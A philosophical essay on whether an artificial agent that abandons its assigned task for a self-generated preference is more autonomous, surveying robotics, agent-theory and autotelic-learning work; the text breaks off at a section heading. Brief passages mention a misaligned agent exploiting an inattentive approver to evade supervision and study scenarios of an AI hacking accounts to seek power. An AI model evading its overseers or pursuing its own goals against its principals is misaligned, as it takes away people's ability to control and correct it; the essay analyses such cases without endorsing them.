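# Autonomy in Artificial Agents: Does Leaving an Assigned Task for a Preference of One's Own Show More of It?

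## The claim and the meanings of autonomy

An artificial agent is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Designers usually build one to do a job and judge it by how well it does that job. Researchers call many such agents autonomous, from the Greek for "self" and "law", but disagree about what a machine must have or do to qualify as autonomous. In *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007) observed that robot builders ordinarily give their agents no preferences, or only a preference for performing adequately. They suggested that leaving the assigned task for a different behaviour that the agent itself has chosen "may be a sign of increased autonomy".

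The remark is a one-sentence conjecture in their introduction, and they offer no argument for it. Their experiment doesn't test it either, because the simulated robot chooses between two lights, and its designers had selected it for approaching either one.

### Three parts of the conjecture

The conjecture consists of three claims, each of which can be false while the others are true. The first is that an agent departs from its assigned task, meaning whatever a designer, trainer or user has set it to do by instruction, reward or selection. The second is that a preference the agent itself has generated causes the departure. The third is that the agent is more autonomous as a result.

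Suppose a cleaning robot in a railway station has a fixed route through the ticket hall and along the platforms. One day it leaves the route and stops by the glass doors at the entrance. This could have many causes. The sensor that counts its wheel turns may have drifted, so that the robot registers its position as platform two. Or an engineer may have written a rule that sends the robot towards daylight whenever its camera signal is weak, in which case the leaning towards the doors is the engineer's. Or the robot's learning system may have adjusted its steering a little on every round for several weeks. In this case, the robot now goes to the doors from wherever the staff put it down, and a month later, with no change to its program, it starts going to the newspaper stand instead.

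Only the last version looks like a preference in Iizuka and Di Paolo's sense. They define a preference as the strength or commitment with which an agent carries out a choice, and they measure it by how well the choice withstands disturbances inside or outside the agent. A preference has to last but also be able to change. How often the agent makes the choice matters less. A robot might end up at the doors every day because of a faulty wheel sensor. To find out whether it prefers them, an observer can block its path or turn it round and see what it does.

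A self-generated preference must also arise from the agent's own activity, without the designer having put it there. Its causes can still lie partly outside the agent. The layout of the station and the light from the street, for example, helped shape the learning robot's habit. Iizuka and Di Paolo hold that internal and external factors condition all behaviour at all times, so the share of internal causes cannot measure autonomy.

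The third claim can be read in two ways, depending on what "sign" means. While the robot keeps to its route, an observer cannot tell whether it has no preferences or has one that agrees with the route. A departure helps to distinguish these possibilities. On the weaker reading, the departure is only evidence of autonomy, so a robot that had come to prefer its assigned route would be just as autonomous as one that had come to prefer the doors. On the stronger reading, the departure itself makes the agent more autonomous, because the agent has stopped serving somebody else's goal. The wording favours the weaker reading, but both readings require the agent to be more autonomous than something, and whether it is depends on what autonomy means.

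### Operation without human involvement

In engineering, "autonomy" usually concerns how much people have to do. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define it as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. They name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their running example is a computer-using agent asked for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At the first level, the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on demand. At the fourth, the agent does the research alone and interrupts the user only when it needs something such as a password or approval for a consequential step. At the fifth, it delivers a finished report, and the user can only read the activity log or press an emergency off-switch. The model,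 tools and environment are the same at every level, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, similarly define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They grade it on a scale adapted from the scale for self-driving vehicles, which runs from systems that can act only as their principal (the person or people they act for) dictates to systems that perform all tasks without oversight. They put the ability to generate goals on a separate scale, as the highest grade of what they call goal complexity. An agent could therefore be fully autonomous in their sense while pursuing only goals that somebody else had given it.

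By these definitions, the cleaning robot does not become more autonomous by leaving its route for the doors, because it already had no attendant in the ticket hall. In the test that Feng and colleagues propose, an evaluator first runs the agent on a task with no help. If the agent misses a threshold of success, the evaluator repeats the run with increasing user involvement until it succeeds. The least involvement that suffices determines the agent's level. A robot that wanders off leaves the hall dirty and needs somebody to fetch it back, so the test would rate it as less autonomous than an obedient one.

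An agent that departs from its task by evading supervision is an exception. Feng and colleagues ask how a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, might exploit an inattentive approver to gain more autonomy. Such an agent does become freer of its user, but it would be just as free if it evaded the approver and then did exactly what the user wanted, so having a different goal doesn't make it any freer.

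In *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI, the philosopher Wheeler calls this kind of self-government the milder sense of "autonomy", in which people cede some significant degree of control to a system within its domain. He distinguishes it from the autonomy of an imagined superintelligence that generates its own goals and interests. The 2007 conjecture is clearly about something closer to the second sense.

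### Means and ends

A system can run without supervision and still have little to decide. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, distinguish autonomy in means, the freedom to choose how to reach a given goal, from the stronger autonomy in ends, the freedom to set the goal. They give three conditions for the weaker kind, none of which concerns where the objective comes from: the system generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts its behaviour when that relation changes. A thermostat fails to meet these conditions because its response to temperature is fixed and it has no model of the room. A self-driving car does better because it models how steering and braking affect its position and adjusts to road conditions.

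The distinction affects what counts as a departure. If the station's managers told the cleaning robot to keep the hall clean, then a detour round a dropped suitcase is a choice of means, and the robot is still at its task. If they assigned it the route itself, the same detour is a departure, though a trivial one. Whether the robot's behaviour surprises its designer doesn't determine whether it has departed from its task. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, mention a designer who uses artificial evolution to produce robots that keep their batteries charged, and who may get a robot that draws on an energy source nobody had intended. That robot still keeps its battery charged, as the designer selected it to do.

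A robot that goes to the doors when it has no cleaning to do there has changed its goal, but an agent can do this without creating the new goal itself. Iizuka and Di Paolo distinguish an agent that switches of its own accord between goals that others have provided, which is halfway between having a goal imposed and creating one, from an agent that creates goals out of its history of interactions. They use "strong autonomy" for the ability to define one's own goals, and they describe their own robot's autonomy as severely limited because they arbitrarily imposed the two internal regions it moves between. A departure from the task would look much the same from outside in either kind of agent. If the manufacturer had given the cleaning robot a menu of pastimes and the robot left its route to take one up, it would in some sense be making its own choice, but only from options the manufacturer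 had provided.

### Behavioural and constitutive autonomy

Researchers in artificial life, who study living systems by building artificial ones, have a different disagreement about the word. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, divided its uses into two groups. Behavioural autonomy is stable and flexible interaction with an environment, which a system can have even if a designer fixed what the system is. Constitutive autonomy requires a system to produce and maintain its own identity, meaning that its own operation makes it the distinct thing it is.

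They find a fault in each. Behavioural autonomy is attributed too easily. Some writers have granted it to robots under remote control, such as a Mars explorer, and one describes any autonomous agent, "be it a human or a thermostat", as having a single overriding concern, what to do next. Di Paolo and Iizuka make the same complaint about robotics, where the word can mean that a machine moves about, runs without a cable or recharges itself. The station robot could do all this on its first morning, while it was still following its route exactly. Froese and colleagues warn that such a broad notion risks making the concept meaningless.

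Constitutive autonomy has the opposite problem. The idea goes back to theoretical biology in the 1970s, when Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the notion of autopoiesis, or self-production, to explain what distinguishes living things. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps regenerating itself and marks itself off as a unit from its surroundings. A living cell is the standard example. A robot is not autopoietic, because its existence as a unit does not depend on its operation. A factory made it, and it remains a robot when switched off. Froese and colleagues grant that this approach yields a more precise definition. But they object that it applies to hardly anything except organisms, and so prevents most work on artificial agents from contributing to an understanding of autonomy.

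Neither family of meanings gives the conjecture much support as it stands. The obedient robot is already autonomous by the looser behavioural criteria, and by the constitutive criterion neither it nor the robot that strays from its task is autonomous at all.

Di Paolo and Iizuka try to keep the constitutive idea but tie it less closely to living matter. They define an autonomous system as one composed of several processes that actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious conditions. The definition depends largely on operational closure and precariousness, both of which a self-sustaining chemical cycle illustrates.

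Three reactions in a dish can form a cycle that keeps itself going as long as it has raw materials. The first makes a substance that speeds up the second, the product of the second speeds up the third, and the product of the third speeds up the first. The cycle has operational closure, because each reaction in it has another among the conditions that make it possible. A system can have closure and still depend on its surroundings, as this one does for raw materials and warmth. Closure also determines what belongs to the system, so a reaction that runs in the same dish with no help from the cycle is not part of it.

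The cycle is also precarious, meaning that each process lasts only as long as the network supports it. If a chemist separated one reaction from the other two and kept the other physical conditions the same, that reaction would tend to run down.

The cleaning robot may loosely pass the first test, since its motors, sensors and navigation program depend on one another while it is working. It fails the second because, if the program crashes, the wheels and chassis stay as they were, and a technician can restart the machine a week later.

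Di Paolo and Iizuka do not think that this settles the question for robots. The chemical cycle has not built itself a distinct body, and they doubt that one can speak consistently of its behaviour or agency. But they see no reason in principle why a higher-level network of processes, such as a pattern of behaviour or of social interaction, could not meet the definition. A robot with a durable, factory-made body might have a pattern of behaviour that sustains itself precariously. They wrote that it was still an open question whether this is possible without a self-built body underneath.

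### Whether autonomy comes in degrees

To call one agent more autonomous than another presupposes that autonomy has degrees. Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, defends that view, and she arrives at it from two intuitions that pull against each other. One is that an agent whose surroundings dictate its responses has little autonomy. The other is that an agent in thrall to an internal plan is a mere puppet. Boden reconciles them by treating autonomy as a matter of how an agent's behaviour is under control, along three dimensions:

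- **Directness of response.** At one extreme the present state of the environment alone determines what the agent does. At the other, inner mechanisms that partly depend on its past come in between.
- **Origin of the mechanisms.** The mechanisms that control behaviour may be the agent's own product or an outsider's imposition, to a greater or lesser extent.
- **Reflection and modification.** Some agents can reflect on their own directing mechanisms, or selectively change them in the light of wider interests or of the problem at hand.

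Leaving an assigned task is not one of these dimensions. Three robots might all leave their route and still score differently. One pulled off course by glare from the windows scores low on the first dimension, and one following the engineer's rule about daylight scores low on the second. The learning robot does better on both but presumably scores nothing on the third, since it cannot ask itself whether standing by the doors is worth doing. A robot that scored high on every dimension might never stop cleaning the ticket hall.

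The second dimension bears most directly on whether behaviour is an agent's own because no designer specified it. Boden's example is Craig Reynolds's computer simulation of flocking. Each simulated bird follows three rules: keep a minimum distance from other objects, match the average velocity of its neighbours, and move towards their perceived centre. The resulting flock divides around an obstacle and re-forms on the far side, although no rule refers to a flock. Boden counts such behaviour, which emerges from self-organising processes, towards autonomy, in contrast to behaviour that a designer has deliberately prefigured. Wheeler, who builds on her analysis, points out that self-organisation also occurs in chemical reactions and slime moulds, so it cannot be enough to make an agent autonomous. That objection seems right. If so, we cannot infer that an agent chose a behaviour merely because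 nobody programmed it.

Wheeler treats the three dimensions as axes of an "autonomy space" but argues that the space is incomplete, because a fully autonomous agent would also have to form a life-plan of its own and revise it in light of experience. One then has to explain what makes the plan the agent's own, which leads to accounts of the self and philosophical theories of personal autonomy.

Boden's account also makes some agents hard to compare. She says that autonomy is greater the more self-generated inner mechanisms direct behaviour, but she also wants those mechanisms to be "nicely responsive to the specific problem-situation". A strong preference can increase the first while reducing the second. The learning robot, on its way to the doors, rolls past a puddle of coffee that it would once have mopped up. Its behaviour is now more self-generated but less responsive to the situation,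 and Boden gives no rule for weighing one against the other. On her account, one agent is clearly more autonomous than another only if it does at least as well on every dimension and better on some.

Varela thought that self-production, at least, had no degrees. "Either a system is an autopoietic system or it is not", he wrote in 1979, in a passage that Froese and colleagues quote, and he denied that there could be intermediate systems. The chemical cycle, for example, runs down if one of its three links is missing, so it cannot be partly self-sustaining. If constitutive autonomy has no degrees either, a robot that lacks it cannot acquire a little of it by leaving its route.

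Boden and Varela need not contradict each other, since she is grading the control of behaviour while he is saying when a certain kind of system exists. Froese and colleagues therefore propose treating the behavioural and the constitutive as two dimensions of autonomy. They consider the behavioural dimension continuous and leave open whether the constitutive one is. Among the graded versions they report, Mark Bickhard's makes autonomy depend on how far a system actively contributes to its own persistence, which allows for different kinds and degrees of contribution. Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno tie autonomy to the number of constraints on its own activity that a system generates for itself. Their version is the more promising for the 2007 conjecture. If a preference constrains behaviour, and if the agent's own activity produced it, then the agent might count as having gained a self-generated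 constraint by forming the preference, whether or not it ever left its task because of it.

### The functional and the dynamical account

These disagreements involve two views of what sort of property autonomy is. One is the functional account, on which a system is autonomous if it performs certain functions, such as generating its own goals. The roboticists Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano, whom Froese and colleagues quote, express a similar view when they expect autonomous systems to survive in partly unpredictable environments by "devising their own goals". On this account, it matters that the system produces the goals, but various internal arrangements might produce them equally well.

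Di Paolo and Iizuka hold the dynamical account, in which autonomy concerns what a system is rather than what it does. It lies in how the system's processes sustain and reorganise one another over time, and goal-setting is one of its consequences. They expect an autonomous agent to move between phases of commitment, when its choice resists changes in its surroundings, and phases of openness, when such changes can redirect it. Someone who held the functional account would look for an operation in the robot at the station doors that had made the doors its goal. Di Paolo and Iizuka would ask how the robot's attachment to the doors had formed, what now sustained it, and under what conditions it would give way.

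## Agents that generate goals from built-in motivations

Engineers have specified in detail several operations of the kind the functional account requires. Some retrieve a goal from a stored list, some use a record of what the agent is getting better at, and some prompt a language model to write what to do next.

### Motivations and goals

In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (1995), the computer scientists Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno give one of the most exact versions of the functional account. They define an object as anything with a set of perceivable features and a set of actions it can perform. An agent is an object with one or more goals, which are states of affairs to be achieved in the environment. An autonomous agent is an agent with one or more motivations. A motivation is any desire or preference that can lead to the generation and adoption of goals, and that affects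 the outcome of the reasoning or behaviour meant to satisfy them. In Z, a set-theoretic notation for specifying software, an agent is an object for which goals ≠ { }, and an autonomous agent is an agent for which motivations ≠ { }.

These definitions make agents very common. An unused coffee cup on a table is an object, but once somebody pours coffee into it, it becomes that person's agent for storing coffee. Luck and d'Inverno call it an agent merely because it satisfies a goal, and they don't suppose that it has anything in mind. When the coffee is gone, the cup becomes an object again.

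Autonomy is much harder to achieve, because motivations differ in kind from goals. Their example is greed, which doesn't describe a state of the world that an agent could bring about but may give the agent a reason to adopt a goal that does, such as robbing a bank.

Luck and d'Inverno argue that autonomy requires motivations because goals have to start somewhere. The cup gets its goal from the coffee drinker, and a piece of software may get its goal from another program, which got it from a user. If every agent received its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so some agents, which they call autonomous, must be able to produce their own goals.

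Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe (2003), in *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*, regard autonomy as absolute, unlike Boden, who grades it along three dimensions. They accept that independence from other agents comes in degrees, and that engineers may find it a useful stand-in for autonomy. But an agent that needs help to reach a goal it has generated is still fully autonomous in their sense. They also complain that researchers often use "autonomous" as a label for flexible behaviour in general, which doesn't identify any process or structure in the agent as the source of its autonomy. In their account, motivations are meant to be that source.

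### A motivation that displaces a request

Luck and d'Inverno illustrate the definitions with a robot on a car production line. It has three motivations: achievement, which they define in terms of fitting tyres; hunger, which concerns its power supply; and self-preservation, which concerns breakdowns. Normally the robot generates goals to attach tyres to cars. When its power is low, it may replace the current tyre goal with a goal to recharge, and when it is close to overheating, it can generate a goal to pause for a while.

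All of this robot's goals come from its own motivations, and even the tyre goals come from its motivation of achievement. A later paper, *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998), gives rules for goals received from outside. It writes each motivation as a triple ⟨m, v, b⟩, where m is the kind of motivation, v is its current strength, and b is whether that strength is fixed or variable. The agent also has a repository of known goals and a function that measures how much satisfying any set of them would benefit its motivations, given the goals it already has. The agent generates the set with the greatest benefit. It drops goals when dropping them benefits it most, and it adopts another agent's goal only if no alternative in the repository would benefit it more.

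Suppose a foreman asks the tyre robot to carry a box of wheel nuts to the far end of the line. The robot's achievement motivation has a fixed strength of 6. Its hunger varies and is currently 2, and it forces the robot to act once it exceeds 6. For simplicity, assume that satisfying a goal is worth the strength of the motivation it serves. The delivery serves achievement, because nobody can fit a tyre without nuts, so it is worth 6, while recharging is worth only 2. No other goal in the repository is worth more than 6, so the robot adopts the foreman's goal.

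On the way, the robot's battery runs down and its hunger rises to 7, which is over the threshold. Recharging is now worth more than the delivery. The charger is in the opposite direction, so the robot can't pursue both goals. Under the framework, an agent can't generate a goal that conflicts with one it already has, so the robot drops the delivery, generates the goal of recharging and turns round. An hour later its hunger is back at 1, and if the foreman repeats his request, the robot will adopt the delivery as a goal again.

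The robot has left its assigned task because of a motivation of its own. But by Luck and d'Inverno's definition, turning round has not made it more autonomous. It already had its motivations at nine o'clock, when it agreed to carry the nuts, and a robot whose battery lasted all day would be just as autonomous even if it never abandoned a delivery.

The departure isn't very good evidence of autonomy either. A robot with no motivations, only a rule sending it to the charger when the battery falls below a certain level, could turn round at the same spot. A motivation that forces action at a threshold works much like that rule. Luck and d'Inverno also allow a variant in which the strongest motivation takes control, and there the difference would show. If achievement were variable and rose to 9 whenever the line was about to stop for lack of nuts, the motivated robot would carry on to the far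 end with the same low battery. To tell the two robots apart, an observer would have to vary what is at stake and see whether the robot's choice changed.

### Adopting somebody else's goal

The robot's agreement at nine o'clock matters as much as its later change of course. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) distinguishes executive autonomy from motivational autonomy, which is roughly the difference between choosing means and choosing ends. He asks what an agent's design must contain so that other agents can influence it without taking it over. One of his conditions is self-interested goal adoption, meaning that an autonomous agent adopts another's goal only when doing so serves a goal of its own.

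He adds a separate filter for beliefs. Promises and threats can give an agent a reason to act, but they can't change what it believes. If the foreman offered the robot an hour on the charger for making the delivery, it might accept, but the offer would give it no reason to believe that the box was light.

Luck and d'Inverno build a similar condition into their adoption rule and describe adoption by autonomous agents as voluntary. In their example, Anne asks Bill to help her move a table, and Bill may refuse. They contrast this with a case where Anne incapacitates Bill and lays him by the door to keep out the draught. Bill then serves Anne's goal as a cup serves a coffee drinker's, but he hasn't adopted it.

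Castelfranchi later relaxed the requirement of self-interest. *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing* (Castelfranchi, 2013) defines goal adoption as X coming to have a goal just because X believes that Y has it. X keeps the goal as long as X believes that Y wants it. Usually X has a further reason, such as payment or a common goal that neither could reach alone, but Castelfranchi allows that adoption can, rarely, be altruistic, with no personal advantage behind it. The agent still adopts the goal through its own beliefs and its own decision, so altruistic adoption is compatible with autonomy in his account.

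If Castelfranchi is right, a goal can be both assigned and the agent's own. The foreman assigned the delivery, and the robot adopted it for a reason that came from its own motivation. This counts against the stronger reading of the 2007 conjecture, that an agent becomes more autonomous when it stops serving someone else's goal. An agent can also abandon an assigned goal for no reason of its own, for example because a fuse blew.

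### Agents that choose what to practise

The tyre robot's motivations concern its work and upkeep. Other designers have tried to build in a motivation to learn. Machine-learning researchers call an agent autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", if it sets its own goals and learns to reach them. Such an agent needs a way to choose which goals to practise, because it learns little from practising what it can already do or what it can't do at all.

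A widely used answer is learning progress, the change in the agent's competence on a goal over a recent window of attempts. If c stands for the share of attempts that succeed, then

progress on a goal = | c in the latest attempts − c in the attempts just before |

The vertical bars mean that a fall counts as much as a rise, so an agent that starts to forget how to do something will return to it.

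A robot arm might have three possible goals. For each goal, it compares its latest ten attempts with the ten before them. It practises whichever goal shows the most progress, but occasionally attempts the others to keep their records up to date.

| Goal | First comparison | Second comparison | Third comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 0.9 to 0.9, progress 0 | 0.9 to 0.9, progress 0 | 0.9 to 0.9, progress 0 |
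| Stack two blocks | 0.3 to 0.6, progress 0.3 | 0.6 to 0.8, progress 0.2 | 0.8 to 0.9, progress 0.1 |
| Build a three-block tower | 0 to 0, progress 0 | 0 to 0.1, progress 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.4, progress 0.3 |
| **Goal chosen** | Stack two blocks | Stack two blocks | Build a tower |

The arm practises the tasks in an order that nobody specified. It starts with stacking because it has already mastered the drawer and can't yet build the tower. As its stacking improves, occasional attempts at the tower begin to succeed. By the third comparison, its stacking has nearly stopped improving while its tower building is improving quickly, so it switches to the tower.

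Counting attempts in this way works for three goals but not for many thousands, most of which the agent will hardly ever try. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2025) gives a language-model agent a second component, which predicts from a goal's wording how likely the agent is to succeed at it. The system estimates progress as the difference between this prediction and that of an older saved copy of the component. Goals with related meanings get related predictions, so practice on one goal also informs the estimates for others the agent hasn't attempted.

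Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in a text-based world in which the agent picks things up and grows plants and animals. Growing a plant takes water, growing a herbivore takes a plant, and growing a carnivore takes a herbivore, so the harder goals depend on the easier ones. Many of the goals are impossible. The researchers compared MAGELLAN with choosing goals at random and with older ways of estimating progress, some of which needed an expert to sort the goals into groups beforehand. They also replaced goals with new ones during training. They report that only MAGELLAN, of the methods compared, allowed the agent to fully master the large and changing set of goals.

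The result is good evidence that an agent can organise its own practice better than the alternatives the experimenters tried. The agent's choices also depend on its own history, since two copies with different early successes would go on to practise different things. This counts towards its autonomy on Boden's dimension of directness. But the experimenters supplied and replaced the goals, and the agent only chose among them. Iizuka and Di Paolo would place it halfway between having a goal imposed and creating one.

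A progress-seeking agent might pass a brief version of the test for preference. Suppose somebody partly jams the robot arm while it is learning to stack, and its success rate falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Measured progress is the size of this change, 0.4, so the arm keeps practising. If its success rate then stays at 0.2, progress falls to zero and the arm stops. Its preference for stacking is real in the sense that it withstands interference for a while, but it lasts only as long as the arm's competence keeps changing.

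The same rule would make such an agent unreliable at assigned work. If the manufacturer had made learning progress the station robot's only motivation, the robot would mop the ticket hall until it could do so perfectly and then stop, since it would have nothing left to improve. The station staff would see this as a departure from the assigned task, even though the robot would be doing what its manufacturer had built it to do.

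### An agent that writes its own task list

Both designs so far select from goals that somebody has listed. Voyager, a program that plays the video game Minecraft, has no such list. Wang, Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built it around GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, and it works in a loop:

1. The program sends GPT-4 a description of the player's belongings, health and surroundings, with lists of the tasks completed and failed so far. It also includes a standing instruction to discover as many diverse things as possible. GPT-4 replies with the next task. A player who has a fishing rod and is standing by a river might get the task of catching a fish.
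2. GPT-4 writes a short program to carry out the task, drawing on a library of programs that worked earlier.
3. Voyager runs the program in the game and sends any errors and results back to GPT-4, which revises the code. A separate request to GPT-4 checks whether the task is done. After four failed rounds Voyager asks for a different task.
4. If the task succeeds, the new program goes into the library, and the loop starts again.

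Wang and colleagues found that Voyager obtained 63 different items within 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the earlier agents they compared it with. When they replaced the tasks GPT-4 proposed with a random sequence, the number of items fell by 93 per cent.

The philosopher Frank Martela argues in *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) that an agent like this has what he calls functional free will. An entity has it if we can't understand and predict its behaviour without supposing that it meets three conditions: it shows intentional agency, has genuine alternatives, and controls its actions. Martela draws on Daniel Dennett's idea that we may treat a system as having beliefs and desires if doing so lets us predict it, and on Christian List's theory of free will. He doesn't claim that Voyager is conscious or that its intentions alter the physical course of events.

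Voyager meets the condition of **intentional agency** fairly easily. If it has set itself the goal of making a stone pickaxe, an observer can expect it to look for stone, try again when its program fails, and stop once it has the pickaxe. Predicting this behavior from the billions of numbers inside GPT-4 would be hopeless. The observer doesn't have to infer the goal, because GPT-4 has written it down.

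Whether Voyager has **genuine alternatives** depends on the level of description. Given its belongings and surroundings, it could go fishing, dig for coal or hunt a pig, and that description doesn't determine which it will do. The computer's circuits may allow only one outcome, but on List's theory that doesn't matter, because free will concerns the options an agent has when described as an agent. *Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024) takes a related approach to language models faced with moral dilemmas. Porter set the randomness of the model's output to zero and checked whether its judgements changed when new considerations came up. This is a lenient test of responsiveness to reasons, since a model swayed by every irrelevant remark would also pass. Voyager does somewhat better, because its changes of plan usually have a clear purpose, such as getting food when it is hungry.

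There is also good reason to say that Voyager has **control over its actions**. The proposed task determines which program GPT-4 writes, the program moves the player, and a final check sends Voyager back to work if the task isn't done. The 93 per cent drop under random tasks shows that the proposals make a large difference to what happens.

Voyager plausibly has functional free will as Martela defines it, but that doesn't mean it chooses its own ends. Martela's other main example, an imagined assassin drone, meets his conditions by finding its own way to carry out a killing, so the conditions fit an agent with autonomy in means at least as well as one with autonomy in ends. By his standard of explanation, the designers' standing instruction also matters. Knowing Voyager's current task helps most in predicting its next ten minutes, but over ten hours it helps most to know that instruction,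 because the next task will probably be something new.

Ordinary observers may not give much weight to the difference between means and ends either. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave people stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In one version, a user told it to make money by hacking. In another, the user told it only to make money, and it chose to hack. In a third, it decided for itself to seek power and hacked the accounts to that end. Participants rated how far the AI had caused the outcome, from 0 to 100. The average was 62.2 when the user had set both goal and means, 79.5 when the AI had chosen the means, and 78.1 when it had also chosen the goal. The last two figures did not differ significantly. Participants were judging causation of harm rather than autonomy, so the result doesn't refute the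 functional account, but it suggests that an AI system's choice of means can strongly affect observers' judgement while its choice of an end adds nothing further.

### Whether only the lower-level goals are new

The obvious objection to all three designs is that the designers chose the motivation, which is the part that matters, and the agent generates only subordinate goals that serve it. Luck and d'Inverno's robot generates the goal of fitting a particular tyre, but somebody gave it the motivation to fit tyres. MAGELLAN's agent chooses to practise growing carnivores, but its designers decided that it should seek progress. Voyager proposes catching a fish because its designers told it to discover diverse things.

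The objection applies most strongly to Luck and d'Inverno's design. Their 1998 rules require every current goal to be in the repository already, so an agent that "generates" a goal only retrieves it. Voyager does more, since no one had listed its tasks in advance, but it was told to discover diverse things, and catching a fish is one of them. It would depart from its assigned task if it stopped looking for new things and kept mending the same fence instead.

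Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe say that nobody can control an autonomous agent from outside, by definition, but that engineers can give it motivations that guide and limit its behaviour from within. They call this control "on-board". This weakens their argument about where goals begin. The chain of goals stops at the tyre robot only because the foreman's employers installed the *motivation* for fitting tyres instead of handing it the *goal*, and the robot fits the tyres either way. When Luck and d'Inverno call motivations non-derivative, they mean that the agent doesn't derive them from some further goal it has, but somebody else could still have chosen them for a purpose.

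Adding chance might reduce the designer's control over an agent. Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, objects that Luck and d'Inverno count an agent as autonomous as a whole once it can create a goal of any kind. He proposes asking whether an agent is autonomous in a particular respect, such as how it moves. He built a program that travels between computers on a network and collects the names of the users logged in to each. A fixed procedure picks a way of travelling, and then a random draw either confirms it, replaces it with a jump to a random machine, or cancels the journey and ends the program. Sanchis says the random component protects the agent from every recurring form of command.

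Random draws make the program harder for its designer to control, and can even lead it to abandon its rounds, but they don't give the program more control over itself. When it stops on the fourth machine, it doesn't prefer stopping to collecting names. Another draw in the same circumstances might have sent it on to the fifth.

A better functionalist reply is that our own motivations were supplied to us too. Evolution gave us hunger, curiosity and a liking for company. Our families and teachers gave us a language and many of our tastes. A woman who decides to take up the cello didn't choose to enjoy music. The objection is therefore too broad, because if agents with supplied motivations can't be autonomous, then no human being is autonomous.

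A motivation doesn't disqualify an agent from being autonomous merely because somebody else instilled it on purpose. Evolution had no purpose in making us hungry, whereas the robot's designers wanted tyres on cars, but parents have purposes too. A farmer may bring up his daughter to love the land because he wants her to take over the farm. If she grows up to love it and runs it for forty years, few people would conclude from her father's plan alone that she isn't autonomous. Where a motivation comes from may still matter morally in other ways.

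However, the reply shows only that an agent with supplied motivations can be autonomous. Luck and d'Inverno's definition requires the stronger claim that having motivations is enough for autonomy. The farmer's daughter can come to find the work dull, ask whether she would have wanted it if her father hadn't, and sell the farm and train as a nurse. Boden's third dimension, the ability to reflect on the mechanisms that direct one's behaviour and to modify them, covers much of this.

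The three designs have little ability to revise their own motivations. Luck and d'Inverno allow that motivations may change as the environment changes, but in their later account an agent has a fixed range of motivations and only their strengths vary. MAGELLAN's agent revises its estimates of progress but always pursues progress. However long Voyager plays, its request for the next task contains the same instruction to discover diverse things. A functionalist can accept all this and add the ability to revise motivations to the list of functions that an autonomous agent must have. Di Paolo and Iizuka would still object, because they deny that autonomy is a function at all.

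## A simulated agent that instructs itself

Di Paolo and Iizuka defend this denial with a simulated agent that sets its own goals but, in their view, is still not autonomous. They call it a computer-enhanced thought experiment, intended to expose a mistake in a tempting way of designing autonomous agents. It is simple enough for a reader to follow everything that happens inside it.

### From a falling object to a changed goal

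The agent moves left and right along a line while objects fall towards it one at a time. It sees with a fan of rays, each of which switches on when an object crosses it. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer devised this set-up to study simple perception, and his agents had to catch circles and avoid diamonds.

Di Paolo and Iizuka added an external signal. The agent should catch circles and avoid diamonds when the signal is 0, and do the reverse when it is 1. They used artificial evolution, rather than programming either behaviour, to find small neural networks capable of both. They also let the network widen or narrow its fan of rays, which was important for evolving agents that could switch on demand. The best agents succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time, with noisy sensors and over a fairly wide range of object sizes.

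At this stage the experimenters still choose the goal. They then hand the signal over to an oscillator, a circuit of two connected neurons. Like those in the evolved network, each neuron follows the equation

τ dy/dt = −y + (weighted sum of the firing rates of connected neurons) + I

Here y is the neuron's state (loosely like the voltage across a cell membrane), τ determines how slowly the state changes, and I is input from outside the circuit. The firing rate is 1/(1 + e^−(y+b)), where b is a constant, so the rate lies between 0 and 1.

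Without input, the firing rates of the two neurons keep rising and falling in a cycle. When an object crosses the rays, the sensors send the oscillator an input, and the circuit stops cycling and settles into one of two resting states. The first neuron fires at a low rate in one state and at a high rate in the other. The circuit's phase, the point it had reached in its cycle when the input arrived, determines which state it settles into.

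The first neuron's firing rate then becomes the signal to the evolved network. Suppose, for simplicity, that input in the first half of the cycle always leads to the low state and input in the second half to the high one. There are then four possible outcomes:

| Falling object | Input arrives in first half of cycle (signal 0) | Input arrives in second half of cycle (signal 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | Agent catches it | Agent avoids it |
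| Diamond | Agent avoids it | Agent catches it |

If the same circle had begun to fall half a cycle later, the agent would have avoided it instead of catching it. An observer watching a series of circles would see the agent go after some and avoid others for no apparent reason, and Di Paolo and Iizuka say this observer could call its behaviour "capricious".

Boden remarks that people commonly associate autonomy with unpredictability, and that even a fully deterministic process can be unpredictable. But an observer who could read the oscillator's phase could usually predict what this agent was about to do. Rohde and Stewart (2008), in *Ascriptional and 'genuine' autonomy*, propose a distinction that applies here, between an observer ascribing autonomy to something and that thing actually being autonomous.

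The agent's caprice isn't a preference either, because a preference in Iizuka and Di Paolo's sense has to last. Once an object is out of view, the oscillator starts cycling again, and the agent makes a fresh choice for the next object. A designer could easily fix this by adding a circuit that held the signal steady for fifty objects, but Di Paolo and Iizuka's main objection would still apply.

### The remote-control argument

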